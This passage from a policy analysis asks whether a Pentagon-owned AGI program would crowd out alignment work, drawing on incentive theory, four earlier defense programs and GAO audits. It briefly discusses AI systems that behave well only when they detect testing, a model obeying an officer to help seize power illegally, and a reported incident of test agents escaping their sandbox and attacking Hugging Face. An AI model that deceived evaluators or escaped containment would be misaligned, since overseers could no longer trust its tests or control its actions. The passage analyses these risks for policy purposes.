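α = (V − γW)/(1 + rσ²(1 − γ²)),

where V and W are the values of a little more capability and alignment effort to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the error in measuring capability. The formula assumes that staff do some alignment work anyway, out of conviction. Suppose V and W both equal 1 and the program can measure capability perfectly. With γ at 0.5, the best reward for capability is 0.5, half of what the work is worth. With γ at −0.5 it is 1.5.

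If every hour spent on a measured task takes an hour from an essential but unmeasured one, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who pays a builder extra for finishing on time and gets less attention to detail. Rewarding an AGI program for deployment speed could similarly draw attention away from alignment work.

Their analysis suggests that an employer can encourage unmeasured work by reducing the rewards for competing work, forbidding some of it, or putting measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs. A program could therefore bar commanders from giving assignments to its alignment staff. It could also create a separate alignment team, which would stop individual researchers from drifting toward capability work, although the team would still compete for chips and time in the schedule.

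Separation also reduces an office's political influence. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, argued that insulation from other agencies helps "missionary" institutions, which exist to advance an idea, survive but leaves them with less influence over those agencies. An alignment office separate from the training team might keep its purpose for years without changing a decision about the model.

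The program's form also affects how safely it can reward capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that strong rewards for output are safer when the worker also owns the asset and so bears the loss from neglecting it. Fast-food chains fit this pattern, since franchisees keep at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. By analogy, a company that would lose its reputation and later sales over a faulty model has some reason of its own to take care. Staff at a federal laboratory own no such asset, so capability bonuses would be more dangerous there and fixed government salaries would be an advantage. The worst arrangement would be a contract that paid a company for capability milestones while the government bore the losses from later failures.

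### When demand for capability helps alignment

The main reply to the crowding-out argument is in the last row of the table. If capability and alignment work help each other, greater demand for capability also increases alignment effort.

There is evidence that alignment research can also improve a company's products. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's judgments of their answers, a method with roots in alignment research. Evaluators preferred the answers of one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. A company that wanted only a better product would have had good reason to fund that work.

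Even if alignment makes a system more useful to commanders, that will not change what staff choose to work on unless alignment work also becomes easier for them or earns them more. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, γ depends on whether doing one task makes the other easier or harder for the worker, not on how the tasks combine in the finished product. Commanders would have to tie the staff's rewards to alignment, for example by refusing to accept a system that disobeyed orders in trials.

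Military commanders would probably want some parts of alignment. They need a system that interprets an order as the person giving it meant it, because a targeting tool that misreads one can kill friendly troops. Predictability matters because units plan around what their equipment will do. Commanders would also want a model that enemies could not manipulate with false inputs. All of these failures can show up in exercises, where officers can see and punish them.

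Refusals are more divisive. Service members are already expected to disobey clearly unlawful orders under military law, so a model that refused to help with a massacre would fit the armed forces' own rules. But any model that can refuse will sometimes refuse a lawful order, and a commander under fire would long remember that mistake. Limits on use, which have already caused disputes between the Pentagon and frontier companies, restrict commanders even when the model works perfectly. Delay is even harder to accept, because the system arrives late and the benefit may be a failure that never happens.

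Obedience can also conflict with alignment. An aligned system follows its legitimate overseers, who include Congress and the courts as well as the officer at the keyboard. A model that obeyed that officer's every order would be reliable in the commander's sense but could still help someone seize power illegally. Commanders would also have little reason to fund research on models that behave well only when they detect a test, because such a model would pass every exercise commanders could watch. So γ probably differs across kinds of alignment work. Military demand might greatly increase work on instruction-following while crowding out work on deception and on limits to authority.

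Theory gives the conditions under which alignment effort rises or falls, but estimating the size of either effect requires values of γ, α and β from observation. An observer could compare the hours and computing power that alignment staff received before and after a surge in military requests. The field evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes mostly from restaurants and sales forces. They thought their model best suited to pay over periods of up to about a year, and an alignment failure might take longer than that to appear.

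Culture adds further uncertainty. In Besley and Persson's model, from *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, staff pass on a culture by socializing newcomers, and the same technology and market conditions can produce more than one stable culture. Two Pentagon programs with identical budgets and charters could therefore treat alignment very differently.

### Whether military discipline produces safety

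Supporters of a Pentagon program can also point out that the armed forces already operate dangerous technology with few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, and described what they called high-reliability organizations. In these organizations, leaders prioritize safety, people train constantly, and important staff and equipment have backups. People close to a danger can also act on it. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop flight operations without asking a superior. An AGI program could copy that rule by letting any researcher halt a training run.

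Scott Sagan tested this optimistic view against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Nuclear weapons were a favorable case for the optimistic view because everyone involved had strong reasons to avoid an accident, yet Sagan found a long series of close calls.

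During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear, mistaking it for an intruder. The alarm spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer reached the runway in time to stop them. In the same crisis, staff at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service and bypassed safeguards against an unauthorized launch. The Malmstrom case is closer to the worry about AGI, because an urgent mission led disciplined people to set safety rules aside.

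Sagan argued that strong discipline can also encourage excessive loyalty, secrecy and contempt for outside experts. People who expect blame hide their near misses, so the organization cannot learn from them. Kettl (2012) drew a related lesson from Wilson in *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, describing officials who each worked within the culture of their own level until breakdowns between those cultures led to disaster. In an AGI program, an engineer might see a strange result as a warning, a manager as a late milestone, and a senior official as a threat to next year's budget.

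Both sides can cite the nuclear record, since the close calls were real and no US weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Feedback is a more important issue for AGI. A carrier crew launches and recovers aircraft repeatedly, and most mistakes are obvious within seconds. An AGI program would do few large training runs, and a hidden fault might not appear until long after deployment. Carrier crews also operate technology that engineers already understand, while an AGI program would be inventing its own. Military discipline is therefore more likely to help guard model weights and control access to computers than to help find out what a model has learned. The Navy's nuclear reactor program is the strongest military counterexample, because it applied strict discipline to design as well as operation.

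### Racing and the choice of owner

Competition between developers raises the reward for capability work no matter who employs the researchers. Forethought argues that a single Western AGI project would have no Western rival to beat, which should weaken the incentive to neglect safety. The gain may be modest, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies too. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products when customers can tell the difference. In the model above, competition can therefore raise β as well as α.

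How a single US project would affect racing with China depends on the size of the US lead. Pooling Western computing power could speed up US development, and a larger lead would allow more time for caution later. Forethought also notes that the lead might not grow, because China could centralize its own work or try to slow the United States, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, and a single US project might become bureaucratic and less inventive.

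None of these steps requires a military owner. An Energy Department project could pool the same chips and suffer from the same bureaucracy. A pause would be just as hard to defend if the project's founders had promised to beat China.

Military ownership could still make some effects stronger or weaker. Beijing might respond more aggressively to a Pentagon project because it would look more like a weapons program. The services might compete over whose needs the model met first, recreating inside the project some of the racing that centralization was supposed to remove. Competition on safety also depends on customers being able to compare products, which is difficult if the results are classified. Moving the project to a civilian agency would probably weaken all three effects and free its researchers from commanders' day-to-day requests, but the race with China would still reward capability.

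## What four earlier military technology programs show

The Manhattan Project, the secret program that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission chose as its model for AGI, moved from civilian to military control and back. Three later defense programs also resemble an AGI program. DARPA's Strategic Computing program tried to build machine intelligence. The Missile Defense Agency worked for years outside the Pentagon's normal rules. Naval Reactors, which designs and oversees the Navy's nuclear power plants, combined urgent military work with a strong safety record.

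None of the four had alignment researchers. The nearest equivalents are safety engineering, testing, and research that did nothing for the next deadline.

### The Manhattan Project

Civilians ran the US bomb effort for its first three years. From 1941, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, coordinated the work of university laboratories and reported to President Roosevelt. By early 1942 the project needed enormous factories to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. Bush's office had never built anything like them, so he proposed bringing in the Army. Roosevelt approved the plan on 17 June 1942, the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August, and General Leslie Groves took command in September. During 1943 the Army also took over the research contracts.

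So the takeover began as a decision about construction. The same could happen with AGI. A government project would need to build data centers and secure electricity before it did much else, and the agency in charge of that work would be well placed to direct the research.

Within days of his appointment, Groves obtained the government's highest priority rating for materials, the wartime counterpart of the DX rating that the Commission wanted for AGI. He chose contractors without open competition, and only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

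The Army had less power over the scientists. Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, first planned to make its researchers Army officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists Oppenheimer wanted to recruit, objected that researchers could not do good work under a military chain of command. Groves agreed to postpone the plan and never carried it out. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract instead. Leading AI researchers have better outside offers than physicists had in 1943, so they could probably insist on similar terms.

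The Manhattan Project's users and owners were the same people, and they mistakenly feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942, the same month Roosevelt approved the Army's role. Hitler's armaments chief and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labor and raw materials elsewhere. US intelligence officers found convincing evidence that Germany had no crash program only in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, then left for reasons of conscience, but almost everyone else kept working. An AGI program founded to beat China would need good intelligence about Chinese progress and an official willing to slow the program down when that intelligence changed.

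The Manhattan Project's safety record was mixed. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it could not, and they could trust the answer because they understood the physics. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an AI system before a training run.

Secrecy caused a different kind of danger. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found staff storing enriched uranium in water, which greatly reduces the amount needed to start a chain reaction. The Army had not told them about this hazard because it thought their ignorance protected the secret. Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman, who told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how neutrons behaved, and the officers gave in. At Los Alamos,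 two physicists died after accidents with the same plutonium core, in August 1945 and May 1946. Each had been performing an experiment by hand that colleagues knew was risky.

Dissent over how to use the bomb came mainly from scientists at the Chicago laboratory, who had finished most of their work and had time to think. In June 1945, a committee there under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited place and predicted that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July, 70 scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition to President Truman, which asked him not to use the bomb unless surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition went through the Army's chain of command. Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman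 probably never saw it.

Even if the scientists were wrong about Japan, their experience suggests a problem for an AGI program. If alignment researchers could reach the president only through the manager whose schedule they wanted to change, a warning could arrive too late or not at all.

After the war the War Department drafted a bill to govern atomic energy, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It would have created a part-time commission, allowed serving officers to hold the top executive posts and set heavy penalties for security breaches. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos organized against it. In December Senator Brien McMahon proposed a full-time civilian commission instead. His bill passed after Senator Arthur Vandenberg added a committee through which the armed forces could object. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946,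 and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

Civilian control under the Atomic Energy Commission did little to restrain the nuclear arms race. The armed forces remained the commission's main customer, and the US stockpile grew from fewer than 20 weapons in early 1947 to more than 31,000 in 1967. Moving an AGI program out of the Pentagon would change who could stop a training run, but commanders might demand just as much capability from the new owner.

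The Manhattan Project also had a clearer goal than an AGI program would have. Its managers knew what a bomb had to do and could tell when they had one. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the bomb project and current AI development "polar opposites" because the government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood the science behind it. A Pentagon AGI program would remove part of this difference by putting officials in charge, but the companies would still hold the knowledge, and the government would have to hire or contract for it.

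### Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing is the closest precedent in subject matter. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing research in pursuit of machine intelligence, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but stopped paying for it before it was finished, so the book is not an official defense of the program. It is also not a full record, because Roland and Shiman never got complete access to the agency's files, although they found many documents in former employees' homes.

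Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the program as a pyramid in which better chips would make better computers possible, the computers would run better AI software, and the software would eventually produce machine intelligence. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that military applications would drive the research, and he needed something to show Congress and the armed services. The program therefore promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system for managing battles around an aircraft carrier. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the book, described these systems as "intended to appeal to the military services".

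The two plans did not fit together, because DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research they depended on. Builders had to use equipment they could buy immediately and hope to replace it with the research teams' results later. The consequences were clearest in the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about ten feet high that the defense contractor Martin Marietta built near Denver.

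Martin was supposed to combine technology from many research groups, let those groups use the vehicle for experiments, and pass a series of public demonstrations. The demonstrations soon took priority in the schedule. In late 1984 DARPA added a demonstration for the following May, six months before the first one it had planned, possibly to coincide with congressional budget hearings. Most university vision teams did not have contracts until 1985, and three groups waited until 1986.

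The vehicle passed in May 1985, when it followed a road for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, roughly walking pace, and steered by its own vision for 870 of them. That November it had to reach 10 kilometers per hour on a straight road and turn itself around. In December DARPA added another yearly event to preview the technology for the next demonstration.

Meanwhile, the engineers learned that detecting a road was much harder than expected. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and mud that trucks had tracked onto the pavement all interfered with the system, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface. One road-finding program worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

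Under that schedule, Martin increasingly aimed its work at the exact tasks in the next demonstration. The obstacle-avoidance software was so specialized that it worked only on roads, and its developers could not test it in a parking lot. University researchers had trouble getting time on the vehicle. In the two months before one demonstration, Martin ran over 400 tests of its own. Martin's computers used a different operating system from the universities', and the company had no ARPANET connection. Charles Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University worried that the program's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

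Other work crowded out research by limiting its time and access to equipment, even though research was the program's official purpose and had its own office and budget. The same could happen to alignment researchers in an AGI program if the engineers preparing for a military exercise controlled the computing cluster.

As a partial remedy, DARPA's computing office paid Carnegie Mellon for a separate vehicle, Navlab, a van that carried its own computers and graduate students. Early on it moved at ten centimeters per second, too slow for any official to want to show Congress, but the researchers could try risky ideas and fail without publicity. They also sent useful software to Martin. In the summer of 1987, Martin's larger vehicle drove across open country, choosing its own route around gullies and bushes, and in November it averaged 14 kilometers per hour on the road.

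The day after the November demonstration, a review panel visited Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the demonstrations and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but by then few of them used it. The Army had never asked for a robot vehicle and had little interest in this one. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988. Its first phase had cost over $13 million.

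Strategic Computing's money was also less secure than its founders had hoped. The administration requested $142 million for fiscal 1986. After Congress cut defense research and a new deficit law forced further cuts, $116 million remained, and $12 million of that had to go to a computing center at Syracuse University. The cuts fell mainly on DARPA's research offices, which lost an average of 27 percent each, while its weapons-oriented offices lost much less. James Tegnalia, the agency's acting director in late 1985, preferred weapons to computers and held back money for the program. After a permanent director arrived, Tegnalia continued to favor the program's applications over basic research.

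At first, computer architecture lost more money than AI. Its funding fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while AI's fell from a planned $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986 and then recovered to $22.9 million. Stephen Squires, who managed the architecture program, cut the prototype machines by less than 4 percent. He had good reasons to protect them, since some were well advanced. But he cut everything else in his program by 86 percent, including general software, development tools and ways of measuring performance, which would have helped people use and understand the hardware.

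A change of leadership did more lasting damage to AI. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in late 1987, thought DARPA was too small to force its way to a distant goal such as machine intelligence. He said it should act like a surfer and wait for a promising wave. He cut AI funding and gave the largest share of his office's money to what became high-performance computing, and by the early 1990s machine intelligence was no longer the goal.

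Schwartz's judgment was reasonable given what the AI of his day could do. But the program had also discounted neural networks, the technique behind today's frontier models. A later Navlab vehicle used them and drove at up to 62 miles per hour.

The program did leave lasting gains. It helped turn parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, from an academic idea into commercial machines. The Mach operating system, which it supported at Carnegie Mellon, later became part of the foundation of Apple's software. By 1987 a speech system could recognize 1,000 words from any speaker with 95 percent accuracy, though processing took ten times as long as the speech. DARPA estimated that the program had helped about 220 students earn graduate degrees in computer science by late 1988. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes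 even the Autonomous Land Vehicle as a major advance in outdoor self-driving.

Military demand also helped in one of the applications. The Navy had its staff at Pearl Harbor use the battle management software early on, and they told the developers what to improve. By 1987 one part of the software did in 90 minutes a job that had taken the staff about 15 hours. This supports the theory that military demand favors the kinds of reliability users can observe.

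Secrecy hampered the Navy project, though. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had no security clearances when they built a second system, for the carrier *Carl Vinson*, so they had to guess what information it would contain and test it on invented data. The Navy removed the real data each time it sent the software back. Alignment researchers who lacked clearances might similarly have to judge a military model without seeing how anyone used it.

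Strategic Computing never produced a powerful system, so DARPA never had to decide whether one was safe to release. The program is better evidence about deadlines and budgets than about how DARPA would treat a system that worked but was dangerous.

### Missile defense

Government Executive's *Shield of Dreams* (2005) reported that President George W. Bush directed the Pentagon to field a first set of missile defenses by 2004 and improve them later, with no final design. To make that possible, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had created the Missile Defense Agency in January 2002 and exempted it from much of the normal acquisition process.

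Commanders no longer had to write detailed requirements for the Missile Defense Agency's weapons. The agency didn't have to report on program schedules and costs in the usual way, and the operational test office, which normally judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, would not oversee many of its tests, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002). The director could move money between programs and schedule reviews and tests.

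The Project On Government Oversight's critique *Lack of oversight in missile defense acquisition leads to waste* notes that the agency could also evaluate its own performance and count nearly all its spending as research and development. Research money receives less scrutiny than money for procurement or construction. An AGI program could likewise reduce scrutiny by labeling its spending as research, especially under the research exclusion in section 1533.

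The Pentagon had serious arguments for this approach. Pete Aldridge, its acquisition chief, said overlapping demands for information and needless paperwork had burdened the missile defense programs. Nobody knew in advance what such a system could do, so detailed requirements would have been largely guesswork. He also said a system would return to the normal documentation rules once the department chose to deploy it. Officials could add that even a poor defense might be better than none, since the country had no defense against a long-range missile from North Korea.

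Auditors accepted part of this argument. In April 2003 GAO found that weapons programs do best when they improve a product in steps rather than in one great leap, and that the agency planned to work this way. GAO's later testimony to Congress, *Defense Management*, acknowledged that the exemption had let the agency field a first capability quickly, but said it had also caused several management and oversight problems.

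The speed led to problems with the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which is designed to hit a long-range missile's warhead in space. Its last intercept test before deployment failed in December 2002, but the agency still put the first interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left the ground. The type of interceptor in the silos first hit a target in September 2006.

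The agency then began fielding a newer "kill vehicle", the part of the interceptor that strikes the warhead, again before any successful intercept. Both tests in 2010 failed, and the first hit came in June 2014, after repairs and retesting that cost over $1 billion. The Pentagon canceled a planned replacement in 2019 after spending about $1.2 billion. Between 1999 and 2019, 11 of the system's 19 intercept attempts succeeded. The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways, since crews usually knew roughly when to expect the target.

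By 2003 the agency expected to spend $50 billion on missile defense as a whole over the following five years, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003). Total spending since 2002 had passed $174 billion by 2021, according to Shephard Media's *Missile defence acquisition process needs more tweaking, says GAO* (2021). That total covers several systems, so dividing it by the number of interceptors in Alaska would not give the cost of each one.

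The exemption does not explain every failure. THAAD, which intercepts shorter-range missiles, missed its target in six straight attempts in the 1990s, before the exemption existed. An outside panel led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, called the hurried testing of that period a "rush to failure". The program then stopped intercept tests for several years to redesign the missile. From 2006 to 2019, THAAD hit its target in all 16 attempts, under the same exempt agency that ran the troubled system in Alaska. Its targets are slower and easier to hit than the Alaska system's, but the program also had time to correct its design before production.

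In 2020 the department gave senior leaders more oversight of missile defense. GAO judged in *Missile Defense* (2021) that most of the changes matched good practice, such as independent reviews of cost and technical risk. The lighter rules that Rumsfeld had introduced for an emergency had lasted 18 years. If Congress exempted an AGI program from outside testing, it could set an end date to keep the exemption from lasting that long.

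A flawed interceptor usually does no harm until someone needs it, and a test can clearly show that it missed. Fielding an untested AGI system would be riskier because it would act from its first day, and a fault in its goals might go undetected in every test. The missile defense record therefore probably understates the danger of deploying first and testing later.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is the best evidence that a defense program can be both urgent and careful. Captain Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, began it in the late 1940s to put nuclear reactors in submarines. The USS *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The United States was racing the Soviet Union throughout this period.

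From 1949 Rickover held two jobs, one in the Navy and one in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and each gave him powers the other lacked. He could make a request as a naval officer and approve it as a commission official. Navy superiors who disliked his decisions could not simply order him to change them, because the commission had its own authority over reactor safety. The arrangement survives, with the Energy Department in the commission's place. Its laboratories design the reactors, and the Navy operates the ships.

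Rickover led the program for about 33 years, until 1982. As he left, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which gave future directors an eight-year term, and Congress later wrote the order's provisions into law. Eight people led the program between 1949 and 2024, a much slower turnover than at the Pentagon's AI office. A director who expects to stay eight years will probably still be in the job when shortcuts taken earlier in the term cause problems.

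The director has authority over reactors from research and design through construction, operation and disposal, and over the training of the people who run them. Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself and kept representatives in the shipyards who reported to him rather than to the builder. He also had engineers build a complete land-based version of the *Nautilus* power plant in Idaho and run it at full power long enough to simulate an Atlantic crossing.

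Rickover started building the *Nautilus* before the Idaho reactor had run, so he too mixed development with production. But he was willing to stop. In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst while the submarine was at the dock. Investigators found that the shipyard had used the wrong kind of pipe, and nobody could be sure where else it had been installed. Rickover had the suspect piping replaced throughout the ship, although the Navy was impatient to get to sea.

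The program says it has run reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident that harmed people or the environment through radiation. Though this is its own claim, a serious release would have been hard to hide from ports around the world. But in April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy thought the most likely cause was flooding from a broken pipe, after which the reactor shut down and the crew could not restart it in time. The restart procedure protected the reactor but took too long in an emergency, and Naval Reactors later changed it.

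Military ownership cannot explain the US Navy's good reactor safety record, because the Soviet navy had similar ships and a far worse record. A coolant leak on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight sailors within weeks, and an explosion during the refueling of K-431 killed ten people in 1985. Soviet designers worked under severe pressure to catch up, and no Soviet official was independent enough, as Rickover was, to hold a submarine in port until its reactor was ready.

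An AGI program could copy much of this. Congress could give its director a fixed eight-year term, a second superior outside the Pentagon, and authority over training and deployment. The director could then refuse a commander's request without risking the job. The Energy Department would be the obvious partner because it already has supercomputers and laboratories.

The model has drawbacks. Rickover's authority depended heavily on his own character, and he was famous for bullying subordinates and rejecting designs he disliked. The Navy secretary censured him in 1985 for accepting gifts from a shipbuilder. Naval Reactors also writes the safety rules for the reactors it develops, so a bad director would be hard for outsiders to correct. That concentration of power would be more dangerous with AGI than with submarine reactors.

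Reactor engineers, like carrier crews, worked with technology whose behavior they could predict, an advantage AGI researchers lack. Naval Reactors might therefore be a better guide to managing a mature AI system than to inventing the first one.

### What varied across the programs

| | Manhattan Project | Strategic Computing | Missile defense | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of urgency | World War II | Yearly demonstrations and budgets | A presidential deadline | The Cold War at sea |
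| Leadership | One general, 1942–46 | Six permanent DARPA directors in ten years | Directors who usually stayed three to five years | One director for 33 years, then eight-year terms |
| Superiors outside the Pentagon, below the president | None until 1947 | None | None | The Atomic Energy Commission, later the Energy Department |
| How a technical fault appeared | A failed experiment or an accident | The vehicle left the road | The interceptor missed | Trouble in the land-based plant or at sea |

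All four programs had some freedom from normal rules, so that does not explain why some did better than others. Naval Reactors differed most clearly in having a long-serving technical leader whom impatient users could not overrule. But it also had better science to work from than Strategic Computing, more time than the Manhattan Project, and an easier problem than hitting a warhead in space. Any of these differences might explain its record.

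Four cases cannot separate so many explanations. If programs differed in only five yes-or-no traits, there would be 32 possible combinations, and these cases could cover at most four of them. The cases and their outcomes are also well known, so a historian could choose missile defense to make the Pentagon look careless or Naval Reactors to make it look careful. Forecasters try to reduce this problem by counting outcomes in a larger class of projects, but they still have to decide which projects belong in the class.

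Comparisons within a case are more informative because they hold more things constant. Navlab and Martin's vehicle had the same sponsor and goal, but Navlab's researchers didn't have to give public demonstrations and could take more technical risks. THAAD and the interceptors in Alaska belonged to the same exempt agency, and THAAD did much better after a long pause for redesign. The US and Soviet submarine fleets had the same military mission, but the US fleet had a stronger safety authority and fewer reactor accidents. In each pair, the program whose engineers could put off a deadline did better.

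None of these three comparisons was a controlled experiment. Navlab had easier roads, THAAD had easier targets, and Soviet industry had weaker quality control in general. Still, the comparisons suggest that an AGI program's legal power to delay may matter more than exactly which part of the government houses it.

### The objection to nuclear analogies

Two of the four cases are nuclear, and nuclear comparisons have become so common in AI policy that some scholars distrust them. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, examined several and argued that they are misdirecting policy. Her sharpest contrast concerns surety, the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Governments physically guard the weapons and build in barriers to unauthorized use, while AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely.

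Gibbons also thinks surety would be harder to achieve for AI even if everyone wanted it. She cites the July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face to get information for their assigned task. Unlike a warhead, an AI system may itself find a way through the barriers around it. A program that copied the guards and clearances of the nuclear weapons complex would address theft of the weights but not the alignment problem.

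Gibbons still finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving one person enormous power, whether a president with launch authority or a chief executive deciding to release a model. A president at least faces elections, impeachment and officers who can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer mainly to investors. That argument gives some support to public control, although Gibbons calls for oversight and regulation of everyone involved, not a Pentagon program.

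A Pentagon AGI would be easier to guard than a company's product because the government would have no commercial reason to distribute it widely. However, GenAI.mil shows that the department is itself keen to distribute AI widely. If commanders wanted an AGI system on the same platform, the program would have to give up the tight physical custody that makes nuclear surety possible.

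## What audits show about how the Pentagon buys software and AI

Few Pentagon programs have a leader like Groves or Rickover who can push them past reluctant officials. Most go through the normal acquisition process, in which the department sets a requirement, budgets for it, awards contracts, and tests and fields the system. Auditors examine many of these programs every year, so their reports show how programs ordinarily turn out, which we can't learn from four famous cases.

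### From requirement to fielding

A major weapon usually goes through six steps:

1. *Requirement.* A military service describes a need and the performance that would meet it, and senior officials approve the document.
2. *Budget request.* The service adds the program to its five-year spending plan, usually about two years before it expects the first money.
3. *Appropriation.* Congress provides the money, normally a year at a time. If it passes only a stopgap bill, the department generally cannot start new programs.
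4. *Contract.* Officials invite proposals, compare them, negotiate terms and choose a company.
5. *Milestone reviews.* A senior official decides whether the program may move from maturing its technology to full development, and later to production.
6. *Fielding.* The program reaches "initial operational capability" when the first units have the system and can operate and maintain it.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 43 of the department's 75 largest conventional weapon programs had reached initial operational capability, after an average of 11 years. Another 17 were expected to take about 12.4 years on average, and the other 15 had no date or a classified one. These times run from program start, so they leave out some of the time that a service spent on the requirement and the first budget request. The auditors studied 104 of the costliest programs, worth more than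 $2.4 trillion in total, using cost and schedule records, interviews, and a questionnaire sent to 72 programs.

These figures describe ships, aircraft and missiles better than software. The department requested funding for over 2,049 acquisition programs in fiscal 2026, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Summary Report* (2025), so GAO's sample covers about 5 percent of them. But software programs can be just as slow. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, after the service had spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it.

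### A frontier training effort on the same calendar

A company that trains frontier models has to order chips, electricity and buildings well before it needs them. These purchases fit the Pentagon's calendar fairly well, since a data center, like a ship, takes years to build and has a price that planners can estimate.

The right amount of computing power is much harder to estimate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites Stanford University researchers' finding that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate it grows 28-fold in two years. A service that requested enough to match today's leading training runs would have less than 4 percent of what the leaders were using when the money arrived two years later. Officials could request 28 times as much, but they would have to persuade Congress to pay for a need that did not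 exist yet, and many of the chips would sit idle if the trend slowed.

Fixed goals are also a poor fit for AI development. A promising training method may be obsolete within months, but officials measure a traditional program's progress against cost, schedule and performance targets set before design began. GAO has urged the department for years to work in short cycles instead, in which a team designs something, tries it with users and revises the goal.

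An AGI program would also have trouble writing requirements, because nobody knows exactly what a frontier model can do until its developers have trained it. An engineer can specify a missile's range, and a tester can measure it. A requirement for AGI would probably either be too vague to enforce or list abilities that turned out not to matter. The list would omit dangerous abilities that nobody expected, so the contract would not oblige anyone to look for them.

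GAO's main advice for fast programs is to begin with mature technology, which it usually defines as a prototype that has worked in realistic conditions. AGI cannot meet that standard until someone has built a working prototype. If the department followed the advice, it would develop AGI as research, separately from any program that had promised to deliver something to commanders. That would also reduce mission pressure, although GAO's purpose in giving the advice was to speed up delivery.

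### What auditors found when agencies bought AI

For the April 2026 report on AI purchases, GAO's auditors studied 13 acquisitions in depth at four agencies, including four acquisitions at the Pentagon. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. They chose the cases for variety rather than at random, so the cases don't show how common each problem is. Still, officials at all five agencies the auditors interviewed reported the same six difficulties: finding technical experts, securing rights to data and software, contracting quickly enough, writing requirements, testing models and predicting costs.

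Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs image analysis for Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, said the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. They later found that they could not hold companies to their weekly deliverables. Similarly, if an AGI contract specified only capabilities, officials would have no legal means of making the company finish its alignment research, however much both sides had talked about safety.

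Maven's managers learned from this and wrote more precise requirements into later contracts. They also tried out several companies on small contracts before committing to larger ones. But GAO found that neither the Pentagon nor the other three agencies systematically collected such lessons, because their policies did not require it. Officials told the auditors they had each worked out how to buy AI on their own. GAO had recommended department-wide guidance on AI purchases as early as June 2023.

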